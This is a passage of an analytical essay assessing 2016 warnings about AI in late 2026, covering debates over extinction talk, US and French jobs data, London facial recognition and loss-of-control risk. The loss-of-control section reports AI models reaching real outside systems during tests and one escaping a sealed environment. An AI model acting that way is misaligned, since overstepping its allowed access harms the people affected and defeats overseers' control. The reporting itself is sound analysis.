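Only the drop of 0.42 in the second study fits the distraction claim. It fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted p-value of 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third study. The third study was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked each person to rate every outcome instead of one per category. Still, chance seems the most likely explanation for the drop. Of the increases in the table, only the 0.18 in the first study remained clearly significant after the correction, so the experiments do not show that extinction headlines raise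 concern about immediate risks either.

The experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines, not the effects on budgets or lawmaking that mainly worried *Nature*'s editors and Richards and colleagues. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a legislature that takes up one bill may have to drop another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limitation and describes the distraction claim as still contested for funding and regulatory attention.

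Another study suggests that extinction may be too weak a message to draw much attention away from other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages might move 1,063 people to act. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and jobs and children did best. The result was presumably unwelcome to the researchers, who take existential risk seriously and want the public to demand regulation. They also found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the statement of May 2023.

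### Newspapers, laws and money

Newspaper coverage does not fit the editors' premise that doomsday talk was dominating debates. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half mentioned risks to society, such as job loss and political deception, and a third mentioned legal and rights issues, such as privacy and bias. Only 7.24 percent mentioned existential risks. A language model did most of the sorting and made a fair number of mistakes, but the gap is too wide for those mistakes to explain. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that articles about short-term risks also increased more than articles about long-term ones in the Swedish press after ChatGPT appeared. However, article counts do not measure prominence,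 and one front-page story about extinction may reach more ministers than twenty reports on hiring software.

Swoboda and colleagues' discussion of laws and money relied heavily on a check that Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about existential risk. He considered none of his evidence conclusive on its own. He noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, although it followed months of talk about extinction. He counted Britain's AI Safety Summit that November as some evidence that such talk distracts, since three of its four discussions of risk were related to existential risk. But he thought it natural for an international meeting to concentrate on global dangers.

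Grunewald also looked at internet searches. Interest in existential risk mostly had no clear effect on interest in AI's current harms or in the people who campaign against them. It seemed to slightly reduce searches about copyright and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. He admitted that the causal model behind these estimates was not accurate. The grants are easier to interpret. The Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But as he pointed out, foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a change of priorities might not have shown up yet.

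Swoboda and colleagues added a later example from California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden AI companies. This fits poorly with the editorial's first argument, because worry about catastrophe had led to a proposal to regulate the industry. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that "some" distraction was possible, for instance where cleaning biased training data and preventing an AI takeover require different work.

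Talk of extinction has not driven research on immediate harms out of the main AI conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,959 papers on ethics alone and 2,874 on safety alone at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The safety count includes technical work on reliability that has little to do with extinction, and nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been if extinction had drawn less attention. The study also found that 83 percent of collaborations were within one field or the other. Researchers who seldom work together may well compete for the same funding, but the study did not measure this.

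The clearest case of an institution giving up work on an immediate risk is the British government's AI Safety Institute, which had originally paid some attention to misinformation and bias, as Meyer (2025) reported in *Fortune*. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks". Critics in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

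Ten days later the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through a prize-style scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on testing AI products. His letter gives no budgets, so it is hard to tell whether the work moved or shrank. Extinction was not the main reason he gave. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, most of which would do harm long before any machine escaped control, though he also mentioned dangers from the models themselves. The timing also counts against the distraction claim, because only days earlier, at the Paris summit on AI, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, according to *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings. National security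 explains Britain's decision better than fear of extinction does.

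## How the warnings of 2016 stand in December 2026

Some of the editors' warnings can now be compared with what happened. The best evidence is about jobs, and most of it comes from the United States.

### Jobs

The United States has not seen "permanent mass unemployment". According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December, the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. It was about 5 percent when the editorial came out.

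The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the past year, but this overstates the improvement, because the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000 in the same household survey. More people were neither working nor looking for work, and the Bureau doesn't count them as unemployed. But only 5.5 million of these 105 million people wanted a job, so they are unlikely to include a large number of workers displaced by AI.

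The editors expected inequality to grow along lines of class, race and gender. Unemployment rates for different groups give a partial check:

| Unemployment rate in the United States (percent) | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| White | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Adult women | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Adult men | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| No high school diploma (25 and over) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher (25 and over) | 2.9 | 2.4 |

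The gaps by race and education are large, but they long predate today's AI and narrowed over the year. Monthly rates for small groups fluctuate a lot, and these figures leave out wages and wealth, so they can't rule out growing inequality.

National figures could also hide declines in particular occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

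The three economists don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persisted when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they controlled for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll records than in national surveys.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used one of those national surveys and found no clear effect. They studied American graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, because young graduates' unemployment is highest in summer and this might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young workers without degrees.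 Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either.

Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The effect on unemployment may also be real but too small to detect in a household survey, which reaches relatively few recent graduates.

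France shows a similar pattern. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Atkinson's forecast that AI would not affect total employment has held up better than the editors' fear of mass unemployment. A few years of data are not enough to tell whether that will last. The clearest sign of harm so far is a difference between age groups, not between classes, races or genders.

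### Surveillance

The editors' warning that AI could make surveillance "more widespread and more powerful" has held up better. Police in London, for example, use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with those on a watchlist. From October 2025 to March 2026 they tested cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The police then planned to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

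The suspects arrested in Croydon included people wanted for rape and kidnapping. Overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because the announcement has no figures for similar areas without them. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Police apparently had no grounds to arrest the other 79, so they do not use the technology only to catch wanted suspects.

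The British government has described the country's legal rules on facial recognition as spread across a "vast patchwork system". In November 2026 it promised a specific law, under which police could use the technology only where they believe wanted people may be present. It also promised independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Under the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law would also cover other public bodies.

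In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but wrote that these technologies "conflict directly with fundamental human rights", including privacy and peaceful assembly. He asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. In mid-November he was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament.

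The police therefore expanded their use of the cameras first, and the law is following. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had asked for the law to come first, citing possible racial bias and a man wrongly arrested after a false match. This is roughly how Atkinson's policy of dealing with harms "if and when they arise" works in practice. Many people, including the editors, foresaw this use of AI, so the lack of foresight that the editors blamed for internet surveillance cannot explain why the cameras came before the law.

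The London evidence supports the editors' warning about privacy better than their warning about dissent. The Home Office's examples involve violent and sexual crime, not protest, and Webster's concern about peaceful assembly is based on what the same cameras make possible.

### Talent leaving universities

Symons's remark that universities were losing young talent to companies is the hardest to assess. Some evidence comes from a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam sorted the answers by hand. Only 0.9 percent were about the norms or direction of AI research, including one complaint that its leading edge is no longer in universities. Another 0.6 percent were about costs, including one response saying that only rich organisations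 can afford the necessary chips.

Few researchers rank the problem first. But this is weak evidence of how many have left universities, and those who moved to a company by choice may not see the move as a loss.

### Machines beyond human control

The editors' "extreme scenario" combined runaway self-improvement with interests that conflict with ours. AI systems now help to build their successors, as was predicted in 2016. In October 2026, Google DeepMind described its own experience, which the technology site Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress. It attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

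Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, sounded different the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed in the meantime, or he may have meant mainly that AI does a lot of the coding, which DeepMind had already said in October. "Recursive self-improvement" can describe anything from a useful programming assistant to Bostrom's intelligence explosion. The October figures fit the modest end of that range better, and neither statement describes a process that people no longer control.

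The evidence about conflicting interests is more troubling. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

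An OpenAI model also got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed and reached the data platform Hugging Face. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explained that engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In Mitchell's view, the model was not out of control, since its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

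These incidents differ in important ways from the 2016 scenario, since the models were carrying out tasks people had given them and did not redesign themselves or stop anyone from switching them off. But they were more than ordinary software faults. By Anthropic's account, its models showed on a small scale that a machine can be dangerous without malice, as Bostrom argued. Mitchell's reassurance also depends on somebody paying attention, which nobody was doing in this case.

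In October 2026, METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The first reason will weaken as the models improve. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

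According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly concludes that today's AI systems in general are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about access to real systems, but much less about the other abilities.

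The extreme scenario has not happened, and the best available judgements are that current models could not bring it about. But it is less remote than it was in 2016, and people can now cite things models have done to defend a somewhat stronger claim than "cannot be discounted".

### The dispute after Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Senator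 Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for his colleagues.

Little of this was new, since *Nature* had published a feature by Elizabeth Gibney that April and Bostrom's book was twelve years old. But the warning now came from people inside the companies, after a year in which AI had become much better at hacking and at working without supervision.

Estimates of the probability of AI doom are poor evidence. Axios collected figures as low as 10 percent and as high as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun thought it "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. People also use "doom" to mean different things, such as extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so the figures don't all measure the same risk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, said anybody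 who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He had been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He meant the figure to show that the basic disagreements about AI's future are unresolved, and did not claim it was precise. He argued that people can't expect to settle these disagreements before it is too late to change course, so he wanted to pause AI development now.

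This argument has the same structure as the one Dafoe and Russell made in 2016. It depends on the mistake being irreversible, and not much on the figure of 50 percent, because by Price's rule a risk of one in a thousand would also be far too high. Critics who show that Hubinger had no basis for his 10 percent would therefore still need a reason to think the true risk is tiny.

Most AI researchers do not name extinction as their greatest worry. In the survey that Karanam analysed, 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 7 percent for jobs. She concluded that researchers' worries are much more immediate than the headlines suggest. But these figures count only greatest worries, so a researcher who was fairly afraid of extinction but more afraid of fraud would not be in the 3 percent. Another 4 percent named the alignment and control of AI. The survey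 also took place in 2025, before the incidents described above.

Philip Ball, a science writer who was an editor at *Nature* for many years, wrote the fullest attack on the warnings. In his September article he complained that journalists had hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger, though he did not accuse either of bad faith. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI incident, and Ball thought the obvious next question was whether Coxon had anything better. Ball wanted urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and other present harms, and he endorsed a suggestion by Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, that talk of extinction may be a "convenient smokescreen" for those harms.

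Ball goes further in his essay of 7 October, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He argues that technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists and politicians then treat those men as the only experts, whether they promise paradise or predict doom. Ball thought people should answer the warnings by challenging this framing rather than by arguing about probabilities.

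The claim that the industry imposed the story fits poorly with the story's history. As Ball notes, Bostrom and Stephen Hawking spread it before most of today's AI companies existed, and two leaders of the nonprofit MIRI published the bleakest recent version. Coxon used it to attack his former employers. Ball may still be right that the companies benefit from it and that it gives their staff too much authority. Knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an expert on extinction, whether they think models are dangerous or harmless.

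Ball is more convincing about responsibility. News reports that a model had "gone rogue" drew attention away from the engineers who left it a route to the internet. But correcting those reports doesn't make the existential risk smaller. A catastrophe could happen because a company turned off safeguards and then failed to watch a powerful system, so people worried about extinction could use Ball's example as easily as he does.

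Other critics returned to the argument about money. *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) argued that apocalyptic ideas feed hype and help the industry attract investment. The timing made this somewhat plausible, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan for controlling its future product would be an odd way to attract investment, and Axios reported that many people saw it as a public relations blunder.

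Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, rejected the prediction of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He argued that constant attention to such fantasies had made AI's existing harms worse. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought Coxon's post was useful because it showed the public what people inside AI labs believe.

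The autumn's events offer little support for Marcus's claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from nearer harms. Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before the dispute, and the British government announced its facial recognition law two months after Coxon's post. But it had been consulting on that law since the previous December, so the timing is not evidence that alarm about extinction helped either.
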